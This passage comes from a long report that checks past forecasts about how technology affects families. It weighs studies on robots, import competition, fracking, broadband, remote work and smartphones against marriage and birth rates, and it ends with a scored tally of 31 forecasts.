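| Women with a job | 66% | +3.7 points | Yes |
| Married | 41% | −1% | No |
| Divorced | 10% | +9% | Yes |
| Living with an unmarried partner | 4% | +10% | Yes |
| Women who gave birth in the past year | 5.9% | None | No |
| Married and gave birth | 3.3% | −12% | Yes |
| Unmarried and gave birth | 1.9% | +15% | Yes |

Per 1,000 women, that is about four fewer births a year to married women and three more to unmarried women. Total births hardly changed, so it would have been wrong to forecast either that robots would reduce births or that they would not affect families.

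As factories in these areas adopted robots, men's employment rose, probably because service firms were hiring, but men's incomes fell. An earlier American study, covering the years up to 2007, found that robots reduced employment. The popular picture of a father who loses his job to a robot may therefore fit the earlier period better than this one.

Some of the family figures are indirect. The survey didn't ask about weddings and divorces in every year, so the researchers measured the share of people who were married or divorced at the time. The divorced share can rise because more couples split up or because divorced people remarry less often. The effect on marriage was larger, and statistically significant, among women over 30.

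Women aged 45 and over show the same pattern, with 3.7% fewer children among those who are married and 21% more among those who are unmarried. But a woman who had three children with her husband and then divorced counts as unmarried here. Anelli and colleagues had no marriage histories and advise caution about this result.

The main findings held when the analysis left out people who had recently moved, and when it allowed for Chinese imports, changes in abortion law, and the electronics and car industries. Areas that later got more robots had not already been showing the same trends in the 1980s.

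The sizes of these effects are less certain than their directions. IZA's *How the rise of industrial robots affects family behavior* (2019) summarises an earlier draft that estimated a 4% fall in marriage instead of 1%, a 15% fall in marital births and a 20% rise in births outside marriage.

Applying the later estimates to the whole country also gives a surprisingly large effect. A rise of 1.1 robots per 1,000 workers is 58% of 1.9, so it would cut marital births by about 7% and raise births outside marriage by about 9%. That would raise the share of births outside marriage by nearly 4 points, but the actual share rose by about 3 points between 2005 and 2016, from 36.9% to 39.8%. One extra robot per 1,000 workers is unlikely to explain more than the whole increase. Scaling up comparisons between areas can mislead because those comparisons miss whatever robots did to the country as a whole,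 such as making goods cheaper.

### Import competition

Foreign competition can also take away factory work, and it tests the theory better because it hit men's and women's industries separately. In *When Work Disappears*, Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2019) used data on 722 American local labour markets from 1990 to 2014 to study what happened to adults under 40 where local factories made the goods that China began to export.

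A typical decade's rise in imports cut the share of young women who were married by about 1 percentage point and births by 1.5 per 1,000 women. It raised the share of children living in poverty by 0.6 points.

They then split the shock according to whether the affected industries employed mainly men or mainly women.

| Effect of a one-unit import shock | To men's jobs | To women's jobs |
|---|---|---|
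| Women aged 18–39 who are married | −3.6 points | +2.0 points |
| Births per 1,000 women aged 20–39 | −4.7 | +2.0 |
| Mothers who are unmarried | +3.3 points | −2.6 points |
| Children living in poverty | +2.1 points | −1.1 points (not significant) |

Marriage fell where men lost work and rose where women did, as Becker's theory predicts. If hard times in general put people off marriage, it would have fallen in both cases. The result is uncomfortable, since some of the extra marriages may have happened because women had fewer ways to support themselves.

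Besides the damage to pay, more young men were neither working nor studying, and men's deaths rose relative to women's by 64 per 100,000 over a decade. Drug and alcohol poisoning accounted for 30% of that difference. Some of the men women might have married had died, had moved away or had serious problems.

Even so, Autor and colleagues estimate that imports account for only 2.4 points, or about 14%, of the 16.7-point national fall in the share of young women who were married. The effect of imports on births also differs from that of robots, perhaps because import competition reduced employment, whereas robots did not in the later period.

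### Robots in Europe

European studies have looked at births more than marriage. Costanzo (2025), in *Robots, jobs, and optimal fertility timing*, compared 59 regions in seven countries from 2000 to 2021. Robots had no overall effect on women's average age at first birth, and total fertility stayed broadly stable.

Automation had opposite effects in different regions. Women had children earlier in regions with many low-skilled or many highly skilled women, and later in regions with many women of medium education. This fits the idea that the job market was changing most for women of medium education, since robots tend to replace routine, middle-skilled work. But the figures describe regions, so they can't show which women changed their plans.

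Costanzo also cites a 2023 study by Anna Matysiak and colleagues, who found that robots slightly lowered birth rates among less-educated groups in some European countries. Anelli and colleagues describe research finding that robots accounted for almost 23% of the decline in German factory jobs between 1994 and 2014, but that new service jobs made up the loss. In parts of Europe, robots have widened the pay gap between men and women. The American pattern of men losing ground to women, and its effects on marriage, may therefore not apply there.

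### When men's pay went up

If lower pay makes men less likely to marry, higher pay should make them more likely to. *Male Earnings, Marriageable Men, and Nonmarital Fertility* (Kearney and Wilson, 2017) tested this with the fracking boom. (Riley Wilson is not related to the theory's author.) In the mid-2000s, new drilling methods made it profitable to extract oil and gas from shale. Wages jumped in places above the shale, for reasons unrelated to residents' attitudes toward marriage.

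The study compared 2,044 areas from 1997 to 2012. It excluded North Dakota and Montana because an influx of workers had changed their populations. Because some places welcomed drilling and others didn't, the study predicted each area's production from its geology.

Every $1,000 of new oil and gas production per resident raised the average earnings of men without a college degree by 4.4%. It also added about 6 births a year per 1,000 women aged 18 to 34, of which 3.6 were to married women and 2.4 to unmarried women. Neither the share of women who were married nor the share who had married in the past year rose, and the estimates were, if anything, slightly negative. The boom was small in most places. Even in the top tenth of fracking areas, new production came to only $500 to $600 per resident in the peak years, enough for about 3% more births.

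Kearney and Wilson applied the same analysis to an earlier boom and found a different result. In that boom, high energy prices in the 1970s raised pay in the coal counties of Appalachia.

| Effect of a 10% rise in local earnings | Coal, 1970s and 1980s | Fracking, 1997–2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Birth rate of married women | +7.5% | +12.4% |
| Birth rate of unmarried women | −25.5% | +12.4% |
| Share of young women who had never married | −9.6% | No clear change |

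These percentages assume that the booms affected families only through earnings, which Kearney and Wilson say is almost certainly untrue. Landowners received royalties, for example. But other influences like this can't easily explain the difference in direction.

Their preferred explanation is that customs had changed. In the 1970s a couple with a baby on the way and a good wage was expected to marry, but by the 2000s few people would mind if they didn't. The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Births outside marriage seemed to rise more where they were already common, but the difference was too uncertain to rule out chance.

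Fracking may have failed to raise marriage rates for other reasons. It raised women's earnings too, by about half as much as men's, which may have made it easier to raise a child alone. Drilling workers may make poor husbands because they work long shifts far from home. Couples may also have waited to see whether the boom would last, although a comparison over eleven years showed no rise in marriage.

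### What this does to the theory

The fracking result refutes the simple claim that marriage rises and falls with men's pay, but it is compatible with the claim that men's job losses reduced marriage. A custom can weaken when jobs disappear and stay weak when they return, so Wilson could be right about the 1970s and 1980s even if higher wages today fail to bring marriage back. In a passage that appears in Marginal Revolution's *Would higher male earnings drive a marriage boom?* (2023), Kearney wrote that the findings cast doubt on the idea that improving men's economic position will "necessarily" increase marriage.

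The import study suggests another reason for the asymmetry. Factory losses cut men's pay and also led to overdose deaths and years of idleness, which well-paid drilling jobs can't undo. Fracking areas hadn't necessarily suffered that damage, so the drilling boom wasn't simply the reverse of the factory losses. Autor and colleagues leave open whether bringing back blue-collar work would reverse how its loss affected families.

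Forecasting is difficult here because the same cause had different effects thirty years apart. Someone who had studied the coal boom carefully in 2000 would have expected fracking to bring more marriages and fewer births outside marriage, and would have been wrong about both.

### The scores

Engels gave no date for his forecast, so the twenty-year rule applies to it. The cause score for working hours is "disputed" because technology made shorter hours economically possible, but laws, unions and people's own choices decided how far hours fell.

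| Forecast or explanation | Checked in | Outcome score | Rival that did as well | Cause score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery draws wives into the mills (Engels, 1845) | 1865 | Miss nationally | No change did better | Disputed |
| Wives' mill work dissolves the working-class family (Engels, 1845) | 1865 | Miss, on stand-in measures | No change did better | Untested |
| After a revolution, housekeeping and child care become public services (Engels, 1884) | 1904 | Cannot be scored | None | Untested |
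| A fifteen-hour week (Keynes, 1930) | 2030, on 2024 figures | Miss | Both did better | Disputed |
| A working year of 1,100 hours (Kahn and Wiener, 1967) | 2000 | Miss | Both did better | Disputed |
| Lost factory jobs for men reduce marriage (Wilson, 1987) | 1990–2014 | Not a forecast | None | Disputed |
| Robots reduce marriage (economists, 2019) | 2005–2016 | Not a forecast | None | Not supported |
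| Robots shift births outside marriage (economists, 2019) | 2005–2016 | Not a forecast | None | Supported, by one study |
| Higher pay for men raises marriage (the same theory in reverse) | 1970s–2012 | Not a forecast | None | Disputed |

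## The internet, work at home and couples

Robots and imports affected families mainly through what men earned. The internet affects couples more directly, because it changes how people spend their evenings, where they meet and whether they leave home to work.

### The forecasts

In 1980 the futurist Alvin Toffler, in *The Third Wave*, described the "electronic cottage", a home with a computer and a phone link where people could do office work. He expected spouses who had seen each other for only a few hours a day to spend much more time together. Some would hate it, but many would find "their marriages saved". He suspected, without giving figures, that couples who worked together divorced less. Couples might split one job into four-hour shifts, and people might start choosing partners for their conscientiousness as well as for love. He could also easily imagine the share of adults in extended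 families, then about 6%, doubling or tripling within a generation.

Toffler hedged most of this. He asked readers to assume that 15% of the workforce would work at home, part-time or full-time, in 25 years, and wrote that nobody could know whether working at home would become the norm. His firmest claim about the family was that if even 10 to 20% of workers shifted to working at home over the next 20 to 30 years, family structure would change "almost beyond our recognition".

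Forecasts in the 1990s were gloomier. Clifford Stoll warned in his 1995 book *Silicon Snake Oil* that computer networks isolate people from one another. In 1996 newspapers reported that a New Jersey man was suing for divorce over his wife's online romance. In 1998 the psychologist Kimberly Young warned in *Caught in the Net* that chat-room affairs were breaking up marriages. In the 2004 expert survey, the computer scientist Peter Denning expected people to have less direct contact and to get worse at it, according to Pew Research Center.

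Rufus Griscom, who ran the website Nerve and its personal ads, was more optimistic. He wrote in *Wired* in 2002 that in twenty years it would seem silly to look for love without looking online. People often reprint this forecast because it held up well, which is another example of survivorship bias.

Anderson and Rainie's *The Future of the Internet III* (2008), a survey of 578 internet experts, included the forecast that professionals would have willingly given up the line between work and personal time by 2020. The experts disagreed about whether the technology would improve home life. Some hoped for flexibility, while others feared that people who were always reachable would be more stressed and have less of a family life.

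### Did the internet isolate people?

In 1998, a study by the psychologist Robert Kraut and his colleagues seemed to confirm the warnings. They followed 169 people through their first year or two online, in 73 of the Pittsburgh families given computers by the HomeNet project. Those who used the internet more talked less with their families, their social circles shrank, and they became slightly lonelier and more depressed. Each extra hour online per week was associated with a loss of about 2.7 people from a social circle averaging 66 and a rise of about 1% on the depression scale.

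The study compared heavier users with lighter ones, so it couldn't show what would have happened to the same families without the internet. The team also recruited many of the families through high-school journalism classes and the boards of community groups. Teenagers lose touch with many friends when they leave school, and board members lose contacts when their terms end, whether or not they go online.

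Kraut's team went back to 208 of these people after nearly three years and reported in 2002 that most of the harm had disappeared. The team also followed 406 people who had recently bought a computer or a television. In that group, heavier internet users generally became more involved with others and felt better. Outgoing people gained most, while shy people and those with little support did worse. The team suggested that either the users or the internet had changed, since many more of the users' friends and relatives were online by then.

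National figures suggest the warnings were early rather than simply wrong. In federal time diaries, Americans spent about 60 minutes a day with friends in 2003, only a few minutes less in the early 2010s, and 34 minutes in 2019. Time alone rose from 285 minutes a day in 2003 to 309 in 2019. Denning's ten-year forecast ended in 2014, just as the steep fall in time with friends was starting. But parents were spending more time with their children than in the 1990s, so it would be wrong to say people had become isolated from their families.

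It isn't clear how much of this the internet caused. The political scientist Robert Putnam had already shown that Americans began visiting friends less often in the 1970s, long before most of them had heard of email. A forecaster who extended that trend in 1995 would have done as well as Stoll.

The warnings about marriage were less accurate. Divorces fell from about 19 per 1,000 married women around 2000 to about 16 in 2018. One study of American states did find that divorce rose slightly more between 2008 and 2010 where Facebook spread faster. But Facebook didn't spread at random, and unhappy spouses may spend more time on it.

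### Meeting a partner online

The sociologist Michael Rosenfeld and his colleagues have asked national samples of Americans how they met their partners. Of the heterosexual couples who met in 1995, 2% met online, compared with 22% of those who met in 2009 and 39% of those who met in 2017. The share who met through friends fell from 33% in 1995 to 20% in 2017. About two-thirds of same-sex couples who met in 2017 did so online.

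Griscom was predicting how people would look for a partner, so the closest measure is the share of single people who have tried a dating site or app. In a 2022 Pew survey, about half of never-married adults had tried one, whether or not they were looking for a partner. The forecast was correct, which is impressive because extending the trend from 2002, when perhaps one new couple in ten met online, would have given a much lower figure.

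Whether these couples last is less settled. In 2013 the psychologist John Cacioppo and his colleagues surveyed 19,131 people who had married between 2005 and 2012. About 6.0% of the marriages that began online had ended in separation or divorce, compared with 7.7% of the others. The dating company eHarmony paid for the study, though the team had outside statisticians check the results, and no marriage in it was more than about seven years old. Rosenfeld found no difference in break-ups, but couples who met online and went on to marry did so sooner. A 2025 survey of couples in 50 countries found slightly less satisfaction among those who had met online. The differences are small in every study, and people who use dating sites differ from those who don't in age, schooling and how much they want to marry, so how a couple met probably matters little once they are together.

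Online dating did not produce more couples overall either. The share of Americans aged 25 to 54 living without a spouse or partner rose from 29% in 1990 to 38% in 2019. Some of these people might have been single anyway, and some of the couples who met online would have met somewhere else.

### Broadband, marriage and births

Fast internet reached some places years before others, which lets researchers use difference-in-differences. Three studies looked at family outcomes.

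Andriana Bellou (2015) found that marriage rates among Americans aged 21 to 30 ended up higher where households took up broadband faster. She estimated that the rates were roughly 13 to 33% higher than they would have been without broadband. She also found signs that the internet was replacing introductions by friends and family. Young adults were marrying less over this period, so the finding is that broadband slowed the decline. The upper estimate seems too large for a change in how people meet.

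Francesco Billari, Osea Giuntella and Luca Stella (2019) studied how broadband affected births in Germany. Early broadband ran over copper telephone wires, and in western Germany a home more than about 4.2 kilometres of wire from its exchange couldn't get it. Families hadn't chosen their homes with this in mind, so those just inside the limit can fairly be compared with those just outside. Broadband raised births among highly educated women aged 25 and over by about 0.2 children per woman. It had no clear effect on men or on less-educated women. Women with broadband were more likely to work at home or part-time, which is probably why they found it easier to combine a job with a child.

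Melanie Guldi and Chris Herbst (2017) compared American counties and estimated that broadband explains at least 7% of the fall in teenage births between 1999 and 2007. The rate fell from about 49 to about 42 births per 1,000 teenage women, so 7% of the fall is about half a birth per 1,000. Teenagers may have learned more about contraception online, or spent more evenings at home.

These results don't conflict, because the women were at different stages of life. Broadband could help a 33-year-old engineer have a second child and also help a 17-year-old avoid having a child. To forecast the internet's effect on the overall birth rate, someone in 1998 would have had to know which group would respond more.

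### The electronic cottage

Whether Toffler's condition was met depends on how you count people who work at home. In a 2004 federal survey, about 15% of workers did some of their work at home at least once a week, the share he had asked readers to assume. But most of the employees among them were taking work home in the evening without extra pay. Only 3.6% of workers worked mainly at home in 2005. Toffler had already claimed success in 1988, telling a reporter that the number of people working at home was "vastly greater than what we imagined", according to the Los Angeles Times' *New Technology Opens Door for More Workers to Stay at Home*. The 1990 census found that 3% of workers worked mainly at home.

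He expected the shift mostly because of cost. He cited a team led by Jack Nilles, which calculated that a car commute used at least 29 times as much energy as working over a phone line. Fuel was getting more expensive and communication cheaper, so he wrote that "at some point the curves must cross". Communication did become almost free, but employers kept people in the office until the pandemic forced them to stop.

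By 2023, 13.8% of workers worked mainly at home. That is within Toffler's range, so his conditional claim can be tested. In both 2019 and 2023, about 70% of American children lived with two parents and married couples made up a little under half of households, so the family is still recognisable. A defender of Toffler could cite cultural lag and argue that three years is too short for the change to appear.

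His guess about extended families was more accurate. Pew found that 7% of Americans lived in a household with several adult generations in 1971 and 18% in 2021, and the share had roughly doubled by about 2010. Pew counts children as well as adults, so its figures aren't quite comparable with his 6%. Most of these families say they live together because of money or to care for a relative, and immigration added to the number. Few of them resemble the "electronic expanded family" that Toffler imagined running a small data-processing business from home.

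Toffler also expected work at home to encourage couples to share housework. Di Filippo, Escobar and Facal (2025), in *Remote Work and Women's Labor Supply*, studied American married couples with a child aged eight or under. They compared wives whose husbands worked in occupations such as software and law, where job adverts offering work at home increased a lot, with wives whose husbands worked in occupations such as construction and retail, where such adverts increased little.

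| Effect on wives of a husband's more remote occupation | Change |
|---|---|
| Annual earnings | about +5% |
| Hours worked per week | about +0.5 |
| Chance of working part-time | about −9% |
| Chance of having a job | none |

Wives in the first group spent less of the day on child care, and husbands made up some of the difference by minding children while working. This narrowed the gap between mothers' and fathers' time on child care by 11%. The families also used less day care. Results were similar for wives who were unlikely to be able to work at home themselves, so the husband's presence seems to have mattered, not only the wife's own flexibility. Husbands in the first group were better educated and better paid, though, and such couples may have recovered from the pandemic differently.

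Evidence on whether work at home saves marriages is thinner and mixed. According to Stone and Ozimek, remote workers are more likely to plan to marry within a year, possibly because they can move to live near a partner. PsyPost's *Remote work could threaten your relationship* describes surveys in which people whose remote work interfered with home life were lonelier, and loneliness was associated with talk of separation. A 2026 paper, *Until Work From Home Do Us Apart?*, argues that work at home makes some couples vulnerable to breaking up, depending on how strictly each partner wants to separate work and home. Toffler acknowledged that some couples might hate the closeness, but none of these studies shows whether they outnumber the couples it helps.

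The experts' 2008 forecasts also look more accurate if we check them a few years after 2020. Few people chose to work at home in 2020, but workers in a later survey across many countries valued the option to work at home two or three days a week at about 5% of their pay, so many did come to want it.

### Work at home and births

Toffler made no forecast about births, and wrote that his expanded households might be "childless or child-ful". *Work from Home and Fertility* (Davis, Aksoy and colleagues, 2026) argues that working at home leads people to have more children. It reports that women have 0.32 more children over a lifetime when both partners work at home at least one day a week than when neither does. The estimate comes from surveys of adults aged 20 to 45 in 38 countries and is adjusted for age, schooling and employment.

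A gap like this can arise from selection, if people who have or want children look for jobs they can do at home. In an invented example, 100 women have two children each, another 100 have one, and working at home has no effect on family size. Sixty of the mothers of two find jobs they can do at home, but only 30 of the mothers of one do. The 90 women who work at home then have (60 × 2 + 30 × 1) / 90 = 1.67 children on average, and the 110 who don't have (40 × 2 + 70 × 1) / 110 = 1.36. Selection alone produces a gap of 0.3 children, about the size of the real one.

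The "lifetime" figure also includes children people say they plan to have. In the American survey, existing and planned children together average about 2.6 per person, but American women now reaching the end of their childbearing years have had about two.

The economists therefore tried two more approaches. First they asked American workers how a lasting change in their work would affect their plans. Women aged 20 to 39 said they would plan 0.15 more children if they gained the ability to work at home and 0.10 fewer if they lost it. This addresses selection because each woman compares two versions of her own life, but people are poor judges of what they would do in a situation they haven't faced.

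The last approach uses census data on actual births and measures how common work at home is in a woman's occupation, rather than whether she does it herself. The economist Emily Oster explains that this makes it matter less that some women choose to work at home because they want children. Davis and colleagues tracked changes in the share of job adverts offering work at home in each occupation and state between 2017–19 and 2023–24. A rise of 10 percentage points was associated with a 4.5% rise in births in a year among women who were 25 to 40 in 2019. If 80 in every 1,000 such women would otherwise have a baby that year, that is between three and four more births.

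| Version of the estimate | Extra American births in 2024 |
|---|---|
| All work at home, survey data (March 2026) | 291,000 |
| The rise in work at home since the pandemic, survey data (March 2026) | 200,000 or more |
| The rise in work at home since the pandemic, census data (revised paper) | 68,000 |

The March draft of *Work from Home and Fertility* (Aksoy, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) gives the larger figures. American women who worked at home reported having or planning 0.40 more children than those who didn't. About a third of women aged 25 to 54 worked at home at least one day a week, so the draft attributed 0.40 × 0.32 = 0.13 children per woman to work at home, or 8.1% of the fertility rate, and applied that percentage to 3.6 million births. This treats the whole gap as an effect of working at home, although the draft notes that selection may explain some of it.

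The last two rows of the table can be compared fairly because both measure the rise since the pandemic. The census estimate is under 2% of births, or about 0.03 children per woman, which is about a third of the survey estimate. The census estimate is better because it compares each occupation with its own past, which removes any lasting differences between, say, accountants and nurses.

Even that figure may be too high. In the March draft, the link between births and remote-friendly occupations was if anything stronger in 2017–19, when few people worked at home, which suggests that these jobs suited parents for other reasons, such as predictable hours. Births to college-educated women also rose in 2021, and Bailey, Currie and Schwandt (2022) describe a "baby bump" among American-born mothers in general that broke a decline dating from the Great Recession. Some of the occupations where work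 at home grew may have had more births because of money or timing. However, the March draft argues that most people settle into an occupation by 30, and nobody chose a career before 2020 knowing that the pandemic was coming.

Working from home one day a week was associated with having more children, but additional days were not associated with a further increase. Being able to stay home for a dentist's appointment or a sick child may matter more than never going to the office, and employers who offer hybrid work may raise births nearly as much as those who offer fully remote work.

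American fertility was still lower in 2024 than in 2019. If the census estimate is right, work at home slightly reduced a long decline.

### Smartphones, births and couples

Researchers have recently blamed smartphones for the same decline. The American general fertility rate (births per 1,000 women aged 15 to 44) has fallen 22% since 2007, the year Apple released the iPhone.

Until February 2011, AT&T was the only American phone company that sold the iPhone, so Myers and Hooper (2026), in *Is the iPhone Birth Control?*, compared places with and without fast AT&T mobile coverage. Access to the iPhone lowered births by 4.5 to 8.0% among women aged 15 to 19 and by 3.2 to 6.6% among those aged 20 to 24, with smaller falls among older women.

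The researchers also ran a placebo test, which looks for an effect where there should be none. Verizon and Sprint had good networks in those years but no iPhone, and their coverage made no difference to births. One of the researchers adds, in ProMarket's *America's Most Effective Birth Control Wasn't a Policy. It Was a Phone* (2026), that births in the areas they covered began to fall once the two companies sold smartphones too. These results are good evidence against the simplest objection, that fast networks came first to prosperous cities where births were falling anyway.

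Myers and Hooper estimate that the iPhone explains 33 to 52% of the fall in the general fertility rate. That share seems to refer to the fall of about 9% between 2007 and 2011, and can hardly apply to the whole 22% fall since 2007. A third of 22% is more than 7%, but the effects were smaller than 3 to 7% among women over 25, who have most of the babies. A third to a half of 9% is 3 to 5%, which fits the age figures much better. Phones therefore probably don't explain half of the whole decline since 2007.

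The effect on teenagers is also surprisingly large. In 2011, 23% of Americans aged 12 to 17 owned a smartphone of any make. If phones affected only their owners, births among owners would have to fall by 20 to 35% to reduce all teenage births by 4.5 to 8%. An effect this large is possible if phones also changed life for teenagers without one, for example because friends stopped arranging parties, but it would be surprising for a device that most teenagers didn't have. The teenage birth rate fell by about a quarter from 2007 to 2011, so the iPhone would account for at most a fifth to a third of that fall.

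Myers and Hooper suggest that people with phones met less in person, watched more pornography and had less sex, citing national surveys that fit this. The timing fits badly for teenagers. The share of high-school students who had ever had sex was about 48% in 2007 and 47% in 2011, and dropped only later, to 32% in 2023. A 2016 study by Laura Lindberg and colleagues attributed the fall in teenage pregnancy risk between 2007 and 2012 entirely to better use of contraception. The iPhone might have contributed to that by making information easier to find, but that is a different explanation from people meeting less and having less sex. In ProMarket, the researcher concedes that the design shows that the iPhone reduced births, but not how.

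Critics quoted in National Catholic Register's *Smartphones and Fertility* point out that 2007 was also just before the Great Recession, and that contraception and the abortion pill were becoming easier to get. The recession is the more serious objection because it hit some places much harder than others, but it could explain the result only if it hit AT&T's territory harder than Verizon's and Sprint's, which nobody seems to have shown.

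A second study, by Nathan Hudson and Hernan Moscoso Boedo of the University of Cincinnati, reached a similar conclusion about teenage pregnancies around the world. According to Euronews (2026), they think smartphones played a significant part but were not the only cause. The same article quotes a German population researcher, Carmen Friedrich, who thinks young people are postponing children rather than giving up on them. German women have fewer children than they want, and the gap recently doubled to 0.41 children per woman. If Friedrich is right, yearly birth rates overstate the fall in family size.

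Phones could also reduce births by reducing the number of couples. In an invented example, someone values an evening alone at 4 and an evening with a partner at 6. If games and video raise these values to 7 and 6.5, that person is better off single. *A Quantitative Model of Non-Marriage and Fertility* (2026) applies this reasoning to Japan, where only 2.4% of births in 2020 were outside marriage, so fewer marriages soon mean fewer births. In its model, better leisure technology lowers both marriage and births. Like the models of appliances and the pill, this one shows only that the effect is possible.

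Smartphones alone don't explain the trends in American couples. Much of the rise in adults living without a partner came before the smartphone, and the share has fallen since 2019, from 44% to 42% of all adults, while smartphones remained in wide use. Mbah's *Decline in marriage and relationships among factors driving global fertility slump* describes a 2026 review by the demographer Tomáš Sobotka, who argues that no single factor explains the worldwide fall in births. He lists insecure work, housing, later parenthood, less desire for children and fewer couples. Phones could be affecting several of these at once, and a study of one company's coverage map can't separate them.

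### The scores

Toffler's claims about the family depended on a large move to home working, which hadn't happened by 2010, so the first two rows cannot be scored. The isolation forecast was partly right because by 2015 Americans were seeing less of their friends, but parents were seeing more of their children. Nobody seems to have forecast in 2007 that the iPhone would lower births, or in 2020 that working at home would raise them, so those claims count only as explanations after the event.

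| Forecast or explanation | Checked in | Outcome score | Rival that did as well | Cause score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work at home saves many marriages (Toffler, 1980) | 2005 | Cannot be scored | None | Untested |
| If 10–20% of workers move into the home, family structure changes beyond recognition (Toffler, 1980) | 2010 | Cannot be scored | None | Untested |
| The same | 2023 | Miss | No change did better | Untested |
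| The share of adults in extended families doubles or triples (Toffler, 1980) | 2010 | Hit, on a stand-in measure | Neither | Untested |
| Computer networks isolate people (Stoll, 1995) | 2015 | Part hit | Trend | Disputed |
| Online affairs break up marriages (Young, 1998) | 2018 | Miss | Both did better | Untested |
| Looking for love online becomes normal (Griscom, 2002) | 2022 | Hit | Neither | Supported |
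| Professionals willingly drop the line between work and personal time, and it does them good (56% of experts, 2008) | 2020 | Part hit | Trend | Disputed |
| Broadband raised marriage rates among people in their twenties (Bellou, 2015) | 2000s | Not a forecast | None | Supported, by one study |
| Work at home raises births (economists, 2026) | 2023–2024 | Not a forecast | None | Disputed |
| Smartphones lowered births (economists, 2026) | 2007 onwards | Not a forecast | None | Disputed |

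## The scores added up and compared with other forecasters

The tally covers 31 forecasts from the cases, made between 1845 and 2008. Ten cannot be scored because they had no usable measure or depended on a condition that was never met. Of the other 21, six were hits, two were partial hits and 13 were misses.

The table counts each forecast once, at the date the scoring rules set. The last column gives the first link in the causal chain that failed: adoption, people's behaviour or the national figure.

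| Technology | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome | Cause | Broke at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appliances | Bebel, 1890s | Shared electric kitchens free women under socialism | Cannot be scored | Untested | |
| Appliances | Gilman, 1903 | Cooking moves out of the home | Miss | Untested | Adoption |
| Appliances | Edison, 1912 | Housewives depend less on servants | Hit | Disputed | |
| Appliances | Edison, 1912 | Housework stops being drudgery | Cannot be scored | Supported | |
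| Appliances | Edison, 1912 | Electricity frees much of women's energy | Miss | Not supported | Behaviour |
| Appliances | Edison, 1912 | That energy goes into paid work | Miss | Untested | Behaviour |
| Appliances | Ladies' Home Journal, 1920 | Appliances save a family 18.5 hours a week | Miss | Not supported | Behaviour |
| Contraception | Sanger and McCormick, 1950s | The pill emancipates women | Hit | Disputed | |
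| Contraception | Rock, 1954 | The pill makes families happy and secure | Cannot be scored | Untested | |
| Contraception | Supporters, about 1960 | The pill ends unwed pregnancy | Miss | Disputed | Adoption |
| Contraception | Promoters, about 1960 | The pill lowers the divorce rate | Miss | Untested | Behaviour |
| Contraception | Doctor in Bombay, early 1960s | The pill levels off India's population | Miss | Not supported | Adoption |
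| Contraception | U.S. News, 1966 | The pill may bring sexual anarchy | Cannot be scored | Disputed | |
| Contraception | Time, 1967 | The pill helps to end hunger | Cannot be scored | Untested | |
| Contraception | Mead, 1967 | Fatherless homes keep increasing | Hit | Disputed | |
| Contraception | Paul VI, 1968 | More infidelity | Cannot be scored | Untested | |
| Contraception | Paul VI, 1968 | Men lose respect for women | Cannot be scored | Untested | |
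| Contraception | Paul VI, 1968 | Governments impose contraception | Hit | Disputed | |
| Factory machines | Engels, 1845 | Machinery draws wives into the mills | Miss | Disputed | National figure |
| Factory machines | Engels, 1845 | Mill work dissolves the family | Miss | Untested | Behaviour |
| Factory machines | Engels, 1884 | Housekeeping becomes a public service | Cannot be scored | Untested | |
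| Factory machines | Keynes, 1930 | A fifteen-hour week | Miss | Disputed | Behaviour |
| Factory machines | Kahn and Wiener, 1967 | A working year of 1,100 hours | Miss | Disputed | Behaviour |
| Internet | Toffler, 1980 | Work at home saves marriages | Cannot be scored | Untested | |
| Internet | Toffler, 1980 | Work at home transforms family structure | Cannot be scored | Untested | |
| Internet | Toffler, 1980 | Extended families double or triple | Hit | Untested | |
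| Internet | Stoll, 1995 | Networks isolate people | Part hit | Disputed | |
| Internet | Young, 1998 | Online affairs break up marriages | Miss | Untested | National figure |
| Internet | Griscom, 2002 | Looking for love online becomes normal | Hit | Supported | |
| Internet | Pew's experts, 2004 | Telework and home-schooling alter family life | Miss | Untested | Behaviour |
| Internet | Pew's experts, 2008 | Professionals willingly blur work and personal time | Part hit | Disputed | |

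| Technology | Hit | Part hit | Miss | Cannot be scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appliances | 1 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Contraception | 3 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Factory machines | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Internet | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| All | 6 | 2 | 13 | 10 |

The cause scores are weaker still, with two "supported", 11 "disputed", three "not supported" and 15 "untested". Griscom's forecast about online dating is the only hit with good evidence that the technology caused the outcome. But he was predicting how people would use the internet, which is close to a first-order effect.

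Economists and sociologists who explained changes afterwards, with decades of data, settled little more. Nine of their 12 explanations are disputed too.

Assuming no change would have been at least as accurate as the forecast in all 13 misses, and extending the trend would have matched four of the eight hits and part hits. Only four forecasts beat both methods: Paul VI on governments, Sanger and McCormick on emancipation, Toffler on extended families and Griscom on dating.

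### How far to trust the counts

These 31 forecasts are a chosen sample, so the counts give only rough rates. Most survive because a historian, journalist or promoter found them worth repeating, and all four technologies succeeded. The forecasts aren't independent either, since Edison, Engels, Paul VI and Toffler made 13 of them. Even in a random sample, six hits in 21 would be compatible with a true hit rate anywhere from about 11% to 52%.

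Nine of the 21 scored forecasts are doubtful:

- Five depend on a stand-in measure or a generous reading. They are Edison on paid work, Engels on the family, Sanger and McCormick, Toffler on extended families, and the 2004 telework forecast.
- Two, on unwed pregnancy and divorce, come mainly from accounts written decades after the pill's approval.
- Keynes's date is still four years away.
- Griscom's forecast is well known because it came true.

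| Version of the count | Hits | Part hits | Misses | Share that were hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All scored forecasts | 6 | 2 | 13 | 29% |
| Without the nine doubtful cases | 3 | 2 | 7 | 25% |
| Using the later date wherever a forecast has two | 9 | 4 | 9 | 41% |

Dropping the doubtful cases hardly changes the share of hits. The choice of date matters more, because Edison's two misses and the 2004 telework forecast all become hits if we allow for 40 to 70 years or a pandemic. This is a reason to wait longer before judging forecasts, but not to credit the forecasters, since all three later hits have a cause score of "disputed".

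The ten unscorable forecasts could matter more than either change. There would be 16 hits out of 31 if all ten had come true, and six if none had.

### Where and why the forecasts failed

Three of the 13 failed chains broke at adoption, eight at behaviour and two at the national figure. None broke because the technology never arrived or didn't do its direct job. The choice of cases explains part of this, because people rarely write social histories of machines that didn't work.

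Some of these placings are judgement calls. Edison's two misses are listed under behaviour because, in Ramey's Oregon figures, women with electricity and running water did as much housework as women without them. But many homes still had no washing machine in 1932, so adoption might explain his misses instead. Moving both would put five misses under adoption and six under behaviour.

Five mistakes or complications come up repeatedly:

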